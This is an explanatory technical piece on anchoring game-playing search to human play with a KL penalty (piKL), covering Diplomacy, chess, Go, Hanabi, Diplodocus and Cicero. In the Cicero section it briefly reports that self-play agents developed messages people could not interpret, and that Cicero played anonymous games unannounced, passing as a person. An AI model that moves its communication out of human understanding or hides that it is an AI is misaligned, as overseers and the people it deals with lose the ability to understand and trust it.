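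That conclusion may be too strong, because the partner was a level-5 agent, which hardly ever uses a finesse. An imitation that had learned the finesse perfectly would still fail if it responded to hints that weren't meant as finesses. People had the same trouble with AI partners in Eger and colleagues' games. When they played cards that no hint had pointed to, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a literal prediction of 72.2%. In human pairs, such plays failed much less often than predicted. The control doesn't settle the matter, since an imitation of level-5 play has no reason to expect a finesse. A test with a partner who does use the finesse would show whether the imitation has lost the convention or is using it with the wrong partner.

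The loss may also shrink with more data. As the training set grew from 1,858 games to 20,000, the correlation between the pattern of gaps in level-5 play and in its imitations rose from 0.84 to 0.97. The human proxies in the AH2AC2 benchmark learned from 147,621 games, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure them. Until someone does, it's unclear whether agents that do well with such proxies have learned to handle a person's finesse.

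## piKL: search with a penalty for departing from human play

In Diplomacy, drawing candidate moves from an imitation network slowed the drift away from human play but did not stop it, because the search could still give a popular human move zero probability. To discourage this, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL, which searches as before but subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's policy moves away from a fixed imitation policy, the *anchor policy*. The penalty applies only while the agent is choosing a move, so the networks need no further training.

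### How far one policy is from another

The penalty uses the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a policy π is from another policy τ:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum runs over the actions a, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose people hold a province 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, while an agent does each half the time. The agent's divergence from people is

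0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

This number is in the same units as the behavioural cloning loss. Predicting the agent's moves with the human policy would give an average loss 0.51 higher than predicting them with the agent's own policy.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the policies. In the example, KL(τ‖π) is 0.37. The order matters most for actions that only one of the policies plays. KL(π‖τ) is infinite if π ever plays an action that τ never plays, and KL(τ‖π) is infinite if τ ever plays an action that π never plays.

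### Reward minus a penalty

Suppose for now that the agent knows the value Q(a) of each action. Under piKL it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

where τ is the anchor policy and λ sets the price of leaving it. Raising π(a) slightly changes this total at the rate Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. So log(π(a)/τ(a)) equals Q(a)/λ plus a constant, which gives

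π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Here is an example with three possible orders for a Diplomacy unit.

| Order | Anchor τ | Value Q | π with λ = 1 | π with λ = 0.1 | π with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Support | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Attack | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

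With λ at 0.1, for instance, the three products are 0.70 · e¹ = 1.90, 0.25 · e^1.2 = 0.83 and 0.05 · e³ = 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 3.74, gives the column. The agent's average reward rises from the anchor's 0.115 to 0.158, with a penalty of 0.026. Always attacking would earn 0.30, but the penalty would be 0.1 · log(1/0.05), also about 0.30, leaving a net reward of about zero. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for always attacking is only 0.03, and the agent chooses another action only about once in ten million times.

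λ is in the same units as the reward. An action that earns λ more than another has its odds multiplied by e, about 2.7, relative to the anchor's odds. The right size for λ therefore depends on how the game keeps score.

If all the actions earn the same, the formula returns the anchor exactly, so the penalty gives an agent a reason to keep human habits that its copies ignore, such as the convoy to Switzerland. The agent also never plays an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, however much that action would earn.

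A strong enough penalty also stops the drift in the game with actions X, Y and Z, where X was the human choice, Y did slightly better against X, and Z did best against itself but earned nothing with X. Suppose people now pick X 90% of the time, Y 8% and Z 2%, and an agent starts from their policy and applies the formula repeatedly, with its latest policy as its partner. With λ at 0.1, it settles at 81% X, 19% Y and almost no Z. Its average payoff with people is 1.01, slightly more than the 0.98 from exact imitation. With λ at 0.02, the penalty is too weak, and the agent moves to Y and then to Z, which it ends up playing 97% of the time. Its average payoff with people falls to 0.16.

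### piKL-hedge, step by step

In Diplomacy the value of an order depends on what six other players do on the same turn, so the search has to work out everyone's policy together. SearchBot did this with regret matching. Jacob and colleagues built on a related procedure called *hedge*, which simulates the turn many times and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done well so far. On round t, a player picks action a with probability proportional to

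exp(Q(a) / κ)

Here Q(a) is the average reward that a would have earned against the others' choices in the earlier rounds. The temperature κ shrinks roughly as 1/√t over the rounds, so the player tries a wide range of actions at first and later concentrates on the best ones.

Hedge never rules an action out. Where regret matching turned regrets of 3, 1 and −2 into 75%, 25% and 0%, applying the exponential to them gives 88%, 12% and 0.6%. (Using regrets or rewards makes no difference to hedge, because they differ by the same amount for every action.)

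piKL-hedge adds the anchor to hedge's formula. Bakhtin and colleagues write it most simply, in their 2022 paper. On each round:

1. Each player i sets its policy in proportion to exp((Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)), with τ the anchor's policy for that player.
2. Each player draws one action from its policy.
3. Each player works out what every one of its own actions would have earned against the actions the others drew, and updates its averages Q.

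After the last round, the agent averages its policies over all rounds and draws its actual move from that average. When λ is zero, the formula is plain hedge. As κ shrinks towards zero, the formula becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution when the action values are known.

The average matters because the policy may keep cycling from round to round. For plain hedge, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the guarantee is only that the distribution of joint play over all rounds approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have gained by committing in advance to one fixed action.

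Jacob and colleagues proved two theorems about the anchored version. One limits how far the averaged policy π̄ can be from the anchor after T rounds:

KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + D)

D is the range of possible rewards and R is the player's total regret with the penalty included. R/T goes to zero with a suitable step size, so the bound tends to D/λ. Intuitively, an agent that plays the anchor incurs no penalty, and leaving the anchor can gain it at most D, so a penalty λ · KL above D would outweigh any gain.

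In practice this bound is loose. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with λ at 0.1 the theorem allows a divergence of up to 10. If the anchor gives every candidate action a probability of at least one in a thousand, no policy over those candidates can have a divergence above log(1,000), about 6.9, so the bound rules out no policy at that setting. The bound is proportional to 1/λ, so it tightens as λ increases.

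The other theorem covers two-player zero-sum games and concerns strength. When both players use piKL-hedge, their averaged policies approach a point where neither could gain more than λ · β by switching, where β is log(1/τ) for the action the anchor considers least likely. With λ at 0.001 and a rarest action of one in a thousand, that is 0.007. Neither theorem is about playing well with people. In a seven-player game, what remains is that each player accumulates little regret under the penalised objective. (Bakhtin and colleagues later tightened that result, showing that for a fixed λ the total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, without a special choice of step size.)

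If the anchor is uniform, piKL-hedge in a two-player zero-sum game approaches a *quantal response equilibrium*, a model of imperfect players who choose an action less often the lower its expected value, but still choose it sometimes. This model assumes that all actions are equally likely before their values are considered. piKL replaces that assumption with data on which actions people play.

### Tree search already has a penalty

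Chess and Go programs had been using something close to piKL for years. AlphaGo's tree search adds to each move's value a bonus based on a policy network's probability P(a). Written out in full, with n(a) the visits to move a and N the visits to all moves, the search picks the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visits approximately solve a penalised problem. Let π(a) be the share of visits that go to a, counting one extra visit for each move. Then the bonus equals λ · P(a)/π(a), with λ = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of legal moves. Visiting a move raises its share and lowers its bonus, so the scores of all the moves drift towards a common level, which we can call α. When they reach it, Q(a) + λ · P(a)/π(a) = α for every move, so

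π(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

That policy maximises Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P‖π). *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also notes that the best policy for this objective is the one that makes all the search scores equal.

Here the policy network P is the anchor, but the arguments of the divergence are reversed. In the three-order example with λ at 0.1, this version gives 33% to holding, 13% to supporting and 53% to attacking, whereas piKL's version gave 27% to attacking. It also always leaves some probability on any action that the anchor sometimes plays. Jacob and colleagues chose the other direction for piKL-hedge because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they report that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

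The penalty in tree search weakens as the search goes on. Once there are many more simulations than legal moves, the penalty weight λ is about c/√N, where N is the number of simulations and c is the exploration constant, so quadrupling the simulations halves λ. A program that searches long enough will eventually follow its own value estimates, whatever network it started with. Keeping the search near human play requires a network trained on human games for the prior P, a short search, and a large enough c.

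### Chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tried this in chess and Go. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues had trained to predict the moves of players on the website Lichess, each on roughly 10 million games between players in one rating band. The Maia networks were the best predictors of human chess moves at the time, but the strongest was clearly weaker than the players it imitated, except at the fastest speeds. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016.

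They then added a search of 50 simulations per move and varied c. They estimate that λ is roughly c/7 at that search length, with a loss scored as −1 and a win as 1. The win rates below are against the same network without search. The chess network is Maia1900, trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999.

| Setting | Chess: human moves ranked first | Chess: win rate | Go: human moves ranked first | Go: win rate |
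|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Over a wide range of settings, down to c = 1, search made the networks both stronger and more human-like, though accuracy rose by only about a point (the standard error is about 0.1 points or less). People plan ahead too, so a network that reacts to the position in a single step is missing part of how they choose moves. Below c = 1, strength kept rising while accuracy fell below that of the network alone.

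Several details fit that explanation. At the best c for each group, search added 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. It also helped more in slower games. For Maia1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move, though the figures for the slowest games are noisy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had earlier found that adding tree search with a standard engine's settings made predictions much worse, so whether search helps seems to depend on the strength of the anchor.

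By comparison, three versions of KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, matched the human move in about 35%, 43% and 43% of positions. They ranged in strength from strong amateur to superhuman. Jacob and colleagues didn't play any of the anchored programs against people, so the win rates show only that the programs beat their own anchors.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program trained on 91 million Lichess games to predict moves, results and how long a player would think. One version searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. The tests covered 7,483 games against 2,412 people across all versions. The version with this search was on average 49 rating points away from its opponents' level, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score about 57%.

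*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) examines which players' moves search helps to predict. Instead of a penalty, it uses a small trained network to adjust the probabilities of the 16 most likely moves according to a newer Maia network, using the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations. This barely improved predictions for players rated 2500 to 2800. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, the share of their actual moves that the model ranked first rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. That band contains only 105 players, and the paper is a single-author preprint, but the pattern agrees with the Maia results in that a human policy needs search more to predict stronger players.

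### No-press Diplomacy

The anchor's task is harder in Diplomacy because the other players include potential partners. Jacob and colleagues used one imitation network both as the anchor and to propose each player's candidate actions, and ran 512 rounds of piKL-hedge on every turn. They compared piKL agents using λ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 with two agents that search without an anchor, HedgeBot (plain hedge) and RMBot (regret matching).

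The table gives 1-versus-6 scores over 700 games each. The imitation policy here is the anchor without any search.

| λ | Anchored agent among six imitation policies | Imitation policy among six anchored agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% ± 1.4 | 8.3% ± 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 44.2% ± 1.7 | 2.5% ± 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 52.7% ± 1.7 | 1.8% ± 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% ± 1.7 | 2.1% ± 0.3 |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% ± 1.7 | 1.6% ± 0.2 |
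| 0 (HedgeBot) | 46.5% ± 1.7 | 1.5% ± 0.2 |

On 226 human games held out of training, the agent with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did. Against six copies of that policy, it scored 21.1%, while a seventh copy would score 14.3%. Jacob and colleagues call this a factor of 1.4, though it is closer to 1.5. A smaller penalty, with λ at 0.001, made the agent both stronger and more human-like than the two unanchored agents, raising its score by 5 or 6 points and its accuracy by about 6.

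The formula helps explain these results. In the three-order example, the anchor made holding 14 times as likely as attacking. With λ at 0.001, attacking needs to be worth only about 0.003 more than holding, or about a quarter of one per cent of the total score, to become equally likely. The anchor then mostly decides between orders of nearly equal value. Many Diplomacy orders probably differ in value by less than the value network's own error, and in those cases the human choice is a better guess than the search's. With λ at 0.1, attacking would have to be worth 0.26 more, and few decisions on a single turn can be worth that much.

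Human-level accuracy therefore comes with weaker play. Jacob and colleagues also ran games in which they drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight imitation and search agents. With λ at 0.1, the anchored agent averaged 15.6%, while RMBot, which searches without an anchor, averaged 36.8%. With λ at 0.001, the anchored agent came first with 32.9% and RMBot got 31.3%. That improvement of 1.6 points is small and could be chance, since its standard error is about one point.

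The clearer gain, among six imitation policies, comes from a favourable test. Those opponents are copies of the agent's own anchor, so the anchor models them perfectly, as it would not model people. Together, these experiments show that a penalty can keep search close to recorded human play with little or no loss of strength. Testing whether people find such an agent a good partner requires games with people, which came with Diplodocus and Cicero. Those agents also used the penalty in training. Earlier programs had used similar penalties in training for other reasons. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had one mainly to help it explore and keep a variety of strategies. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), the penalty used to train Hanabi human proxies takes the KL divergence in the same direction as the one in tree search.

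### The same penalty in Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative game with no opponent to exploit. Their imitation policy learned from 235,954 two-player games on the website Board Game Arena, in which people averaged 15.88 points. For each legal move a, the search samples hands the agent might be holding and plays out the game with the imitation policy in both seats. Q(a) is the average score, and the agent picks moves with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run up to 25.

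| λ | Human moves ranked first | Average score with its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 63.6% | 8.81 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 20.23 |

Search without the penalty matched people on a quarter of their moves, even though it assumed a partner who played like a person. Many moves in Hanabi lead to nearly the same final score, so the search can depart from human play for almost no gain. It also scored lower when paired with a copy of itself than search with a moderate penalty did. Each copy assumed that the other was playing the imitation policy, an assumption that was badly wrong without the penalty and more nearly true with it.

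With λ at 10, the agent predicted human moves at least as well as the imitation policy and averaged 15.23 when playing with a copy of itself. Much of the jump from 8.81 comes from avoiding blunders. This version of the game gives zero points after a third mistake, and a policy that samples its moves, even with human probabilities, will eventually pick some terrible ones. Always choosing the imitation policy's most likely move raised its average to 19.72, and search with λ at 10 raised that to 21.98. After looking at games, Jacob and colleagues judged that the anchored agent kept the human signalling conventions while making fewer of these blunders.

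### What the anchor can't supply

The anchor's quality is limited by the human games it is trained on. Large collections of these games are easy to find in chess but hard to find nearly everywhere else. Even with 91 million games, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the number of human games, rather than the size of the network, was limiting Allie. For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues enlarged a much smaller dataset by randomly relabelling the seven powers, which gives up to 5,040 versions of each position.

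Large datasets can also contain less human play than they appear to. Carlson found that 76% to 98% of the raw data from Lichess players rated above 3000 came from accounts labelled as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules. An anchor trained on those games without filtering would largely have imitated chess engines.

The agent inherits gaps in the imitation network. In Diplomacy, it never plays an order that the network never proposes, whatever the value of λ. Rare conventions can also be lost. The small Hanabi imitation network that Fukushima and Puphal trained seemed to have lost the finesse, or at least to use it at the wrong times. Suppose people would play a finesse in some position 90% of the time, but the imitation network plays it 2% of the time and another move 98%. With λ at 2, the finesse has to be worth about 8 points more than the other move before the agent plays the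 two equally often, and no single play in Hanabi is normally worth that much. The same penalty that preserves the conventions the network learned therefore pushes the agent away from this one.

The penalty doesn't separate conventions from mistakes. If most people make the same poor move, the penalty favours that move until the search finds one that is better by a wide enough margin. It gives no extra weight to a convention that matters only because partners understand it. If a dataset mixes groups with different conventions, the imitation policy averages them, so an agent anchored to that policy may switch conventions in the middle of a game, even though every person in the data kept to one.

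piKL also applies a single λ to every player in its search, including the agent itself. With λ at 0.1 it predicts people well and plays cautiously. With λ at 0.001 it plays strongly, but it plans as if the six people around it were nearly as calculating as it is.

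## Diplodocus and Cicero: the penalty in training and in play against people

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL by letting λ vary between players and by applying the penalty during self-play training as well as when the agent chooses a move. They tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament with people. Many of the same researchers at Meta also built Cicero, which plays the full game, including messages.

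### A different λ for each type of player

The search algorithm DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL) keeps piKL's formula, in which a move's probability is proportional to its anchor probability times exp(value/λ), but each player draws a new λ from a list on every round of the search. On all but the first turn of a game, the list is 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. You can read these as four types of player, from one who chooses moves almost entirely by value to one who plays much like the average person in the game records. Because each opponent's type is unknown, the search computes moves against the mixture.

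Suppose people choose one order 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time. The table shows how often each type would choose the better order.

| The better order is worth | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 more | 11% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 0.1 more | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Even when the difference is a tenth of the total score, the mixture gives the worse order a 19% chance, because players of the most human type often miss the better one. A single λ of 0.01 would give it a 0.04% chance. Bakhtin and colleagues think the mixture may work better with different playing styles, and they found that it performed better in practice.

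The agent doesn't use the mixture for its own move. It plays with λ at 0.0001, so a ninefold human preference for one order gives way to a gain of about 0.0002 from another. (On the first turn the list runs from 0.01 to about 0.3, and the agent plays with λ at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.)

Diplodocus's own choices are therefore only very weakly tied to human play. The human influence comes mostly through its predictions of the other six players, to which it plays close to a best response. This can be enough to preserve a convention. In the two-action game where people pick A 90% of the time, an agent that predicts this correctly will pick A even with no penalty on its own play. But very little keeps the agent following a human habit that earns it nothing or that its value network underrates.

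### Self-play with a fixed anchor

The training method, RL-DiL-piKL, uses the same loop as DORA, except that the networks start from ones trained on about 46,000 human games and DiL-piKL replaces regret matching as the search. The anchor policy stays fixed throughout training. If it were updated to match the agent's latest policy, the penalty would measure only the latest small step away from human play, not the total distance.

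The value network also improves. It estimates what a position is worth if everyone goes on to play as the search predicts, and the search now predicts play that resembles people's but has fewer blunders than the imitation policy's. Bakhtin and colleagues credit this with better judgement of positions that require accurate play, such as stalemate lines, where a defender can hold out only by giving exactly the right orders.

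The policy network learns to predict the moves of a randomly drawn type. The candidate moves it later proposes therefore include both the moves people usually make and stronger ones they tend to overlook. The researchers found that this variety made double oracle unnecessary for discovering new moves.

Diplodocus has two versions. In training, each player's λ was either 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High, and either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low. About half the players in Diplodocus-Low's training therefore had almost no penalty for departing from human play, which might seem to allow the drift that the penalty is meant to prevent.

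The game with actions X, Y and Z suggests why it need not. People mostly pick X. Y does slightly better with them, while Z earns nothing when the partner picks X but the most when both players pick Z. Suppose half the players have λ at 0.1, which anchors them to human play, and half have λ at 0.0001, which leaves them nearly free. The nearly free half moves to Y at once. It would move on to Z only if its partners picked Y more than about 92% of the time, but the anchored half keeps picking X about 80% of the time, so partners as a whole pick Y only about 60% of the time. The nearly free players therefore stay at Y, where they earn 1.11 with people. In the same game, piKL with a single λ of 0.1 earned 1.01. Real Diplomacy may not work this way, but the example shows how some anchored players can keep the others from moving further from human play.

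Most of the benefit came from training rather than from the new search. Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL did little or no better than plain hedge when added to networks that had only imitated people, but gave a large improvement when added to the networks trained with the penalty.

### What training did to human-likeness

Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how an agent's agreement with people changes during self-play. At successive points in training, they recorded each agent's score in games against six HedgeBots and how often its policy network's top-ranked order matched the one a person had given. The human orders came from about 630 games that the imitation policy had not trained on.

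Diplodocus-High improved its score substantially while its accuracy at predicting human orders stayed high. The agents trained without a penalty moved away from human play as training went on, and ended up far behind on both measures. DORA started from random parameters, so it had learned nothing from human play that self-play could remove. HumanDNVI started as a copy of the imitation policy, and self-play reduced its ability to predict human orders. This is the clearest evidence in Diplomacy that training on reward can remove what an agent learned from people, and that a penalty can prevent most of the loss.

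But the accuracy figures describe the policy network before search. Diplodocus's network learns to predict a mixture of types, half of them with λ at 0.1, so the curve partly shows how well the agent still models people. It doesn't show how often the moves Diplodocus finally plays, with λ at 0.0001, match a person's.

### Diplodocus among programs

The researchers compared finished agents by filling games with random draws from a pool of eight programs plus the agent under test. One program played the best reply to the imitation policy, two ran regret matching on imitation networks, four ran DiL-piKL on imitation networks, and one had trained by self-play with the penalty. Each test took 1,000 games, and the standard error on each score was about one point.

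| Agent | How it trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the penalty | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 28% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with human proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 18% |
| HumanDNVI | Self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Imitation only, with search added | 14% |
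| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

Compared with HedgeBot, which had no self-play training, agents trained by self-play from a human start scored one point higher without the penalty and 14 or 15 points higher with it. The pool favoured Diplodocus, though, because five of the eight programs in it used the same kind of search and nearly all relied on networks trained only to imitate people.

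BRBot is a useful control because it takes responding to people to the extreme. In its training games, one player maximised reward with no penalty while the other six followed the imitation policy exactly. An agent trained this way learns to exploit the imitation policy's mistakes, including terrible moves that people rarely make. Diplodocus models the other players as making some mistakes, but fewer bad ones, and this seems to have been the better assumption.

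### The tournament with people

The researchers entered BRBot, DORA and both versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Players had five minutes per turn. The researchers paid the people by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion. The Elo ranking covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games, and it adjusts for opponents' strength and the power each player drew.

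| Player | Games | Average score | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players, or that it clearly differs from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is four points, with a standard error of nearly six. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much less likely to be due to chance. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one had played two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, so those games ended before the agents and people expected.

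DORA's 13% was poor, but the people in its games averaged only 14.5%, so an agent that had never seen a human game did almost as well as a typical participant. Weak coordination wasn't its only problem. One of three experts who later reviewed the games said that DORA made easily avoidable blunders even when working alone.

HumanDNVI did not play in the tournament, so the evidence that self-play from a human start makes an agent a worse partner still comes from games with human-like programs, not people.

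The three experts each reviewed 28 games, seven per agent, without knowing which agent was which. All of them picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, as the most human-like and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which of the two. One called Diplodocus-High "a boring human, but a human nonetheless" and thought Diplodocus-Low exceptional. Another rated Diplodocus-Low very weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the games, since each expert saw different ones and only seven per agent.

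The experts' comments on cooperation suggest what each agent had learned from its training. The first expert thought that DORA offered sensible supports but misjudged how people would react, for instance by not expecting them to hold a grudge. BRBot signalled to everybody at once, which that expert considered the same as signalling nothing. Two experts praised Diplodocus-Low for using supports and builds to propose alliances much as people do, although one of them noticed that it reconsidered its alliances every turn.

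Diplodocus also found strategies that people avoid. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus repeatedly played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly as a naval one. He hesitantly adopted some of its ideas. This unusual play is consistent with the very small λ used for the agent's own moves. Its partners could still work with it, even though parts of its strategy were new to them.

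### Why messages need an anchor

Cicero had to converse with other players as well as choose moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, published online November 2022) that it sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

Self-play alone can't teach an agent English, because nothing in the rules connects the word "support" to a support order, and any other word would do as well. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that training with a varied population can't solve the problem either, because no population could cover so many possible languages. In earlier experiments with other games, agents that developed their language through self-play completed their tasks well with messages that people couldn't interpret.

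Cicero's dialogue model therefore learned from text people had written, not from reward, and self-play trained only the networks that choose and evaluate moves. Simulating whole conversations during self-play would also have taken a huge amount of compute. So Cicero is not evidence that a penalty can keep language human when the language model is trained for reward.

The anchor is still essential in Cicero because the conversation affects piKL's predictions, and therefore planning, through it. Cicero's anchor policy takes into account the conversation as well as the board, so it predicts how people act after a particular exchange. If λ were zero, piKL would predict the same moves after an offer of peace as after a declaration of war, except where the messages changed the list of moves it considered.

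### How Cicero plans with a conversation

During negotiations, Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. For each of the other six players, it computes an anchor for itself and that player from their shared conversation, then runs DiL-piKL for the two of them while the remaining five follow a policy learned in self-play. The pairing matters because conversations in Diplomacy are private. If Cicero is arranging an attack with Italy, its prediction for Austria must not depend on that conversation, which Austria can't see.

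Cicero then combines the six predictions, allowing for the possibility that other players have been coordinating out of its sight. Finally, it chooses the action a with the highest

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

where u(a) is the action's expected value against those predictions, τ(a) is the anchor's probability for it given the conversation, and λ is 0.003. This is the same penalty as before, since the KL divergence of always playing a from the anchor is −log τ(a). If people in Cicero's position would give a promised support nine times as often as they would withhold it, withholding it has to be worth 0.0066 more. That is a small price, but it is 30 times what Diplodocus would require. Cicero uses larger values of λ when it predicts other players.

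In one example, Cicero is playing France and has just proposed a truce to England, which it is fighting. If England agrees to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, and it pulls back its own fleet as agreed. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees only if France abandons two coastal positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies there, because giving up the positions would leave it too exposed. The value of the moves limits how much Cicero relies on what England has said.

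Self-play for Cicero also needed a single anchor for the combined actions of all seven players, because players who talk to each other coordinate, and separate anchors for each player miss this. Suppose England and France attack Germany in half of all games, always by agreement. Separate anchors would give each country a 50% chance of attacking, which predicts a joint attack in only 25% of games. The single anchor, which again stays fixed throughout, includes the effects of human conversations, so training doesn't have to simulate any.

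### From plans to messages

The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on text from the internet. The researchers trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 webDiplomacy games. Imitation alone would have produced plausible messages unconnected to Cicero's plans, so they trained the model to write each message from an *intent*, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient.

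The training games did not include intents, and the moves players eventually made are an unreliable substitute because players lie and change their minds. The researchers instead trained a model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where another model judged the player truthful. For each message, the move-prediction model was given the conversation up to that point, with an agreement added at the end, and predicted what the two players would do. These predictions served as the intent labels, and they fitted the messages 97% of the time on a small test set, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

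During a game, the planning module supplies the intent behind each message. Cicero's half is the action it currently plans to take. The recipient's half is the action that is best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to choose. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria and the recipient might help, Cicero might ask for support there.

Expert players rated messages for 126 game situations. They judged 93% of the full model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version without the board or the intent. They considered 37% of the full model's messages notably better than an average person's, compared with 21% for the other version.

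Cicero then filters what the model writes:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. On 362 test messages, they caught 83% of the nonsensical ones.
- Another filter rejects messages that make the intended moves seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of those that contradicted the intent, and it rejected 24% of all messages.
- A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and rejects those that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. Experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time.

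Other filters remove toxic language and repetition. None of them uses reward to change the dialogue model, so it still produced the remaining messages by imitating people.

### Cicero's results on webDiplomacy

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

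Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. The researchers describe its score as more than double the human average, but that comparison is less fair because Cicero's high score pulls its opponents' average down. Diplodocus-High scored 27% against a different group of players, so the two scores don't show which agent is stronger.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a program. webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Brown and colleagues did not announce the agent in these games. They wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as a person, and in an earlier experiment without messages some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. No in-game message showed that anyone had recognised Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. The researchers think time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.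 They told all the players about the agent afterwards.

### Whether Cicero won by cooperating

The league results don't show how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its conversation. They ran 24 games with 69 human players from Diplomacy forums, two to four in each game, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew that Cicero was playing.

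Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won only about 14 if all players had been equally strong. People who played Austria ended with an average of 1.0 supply centres, compared with 7.9 for Cicero. For Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.9 for people and 4.1 for Cicero.

To measure how much talking helps Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which it played all seven powers. Three copies could exchange messages and four could not. In some games the three talked normally, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in others their messages were replaced by random ones from old games. The best condition gained 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers concluded that Cicero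 wins by tactics.

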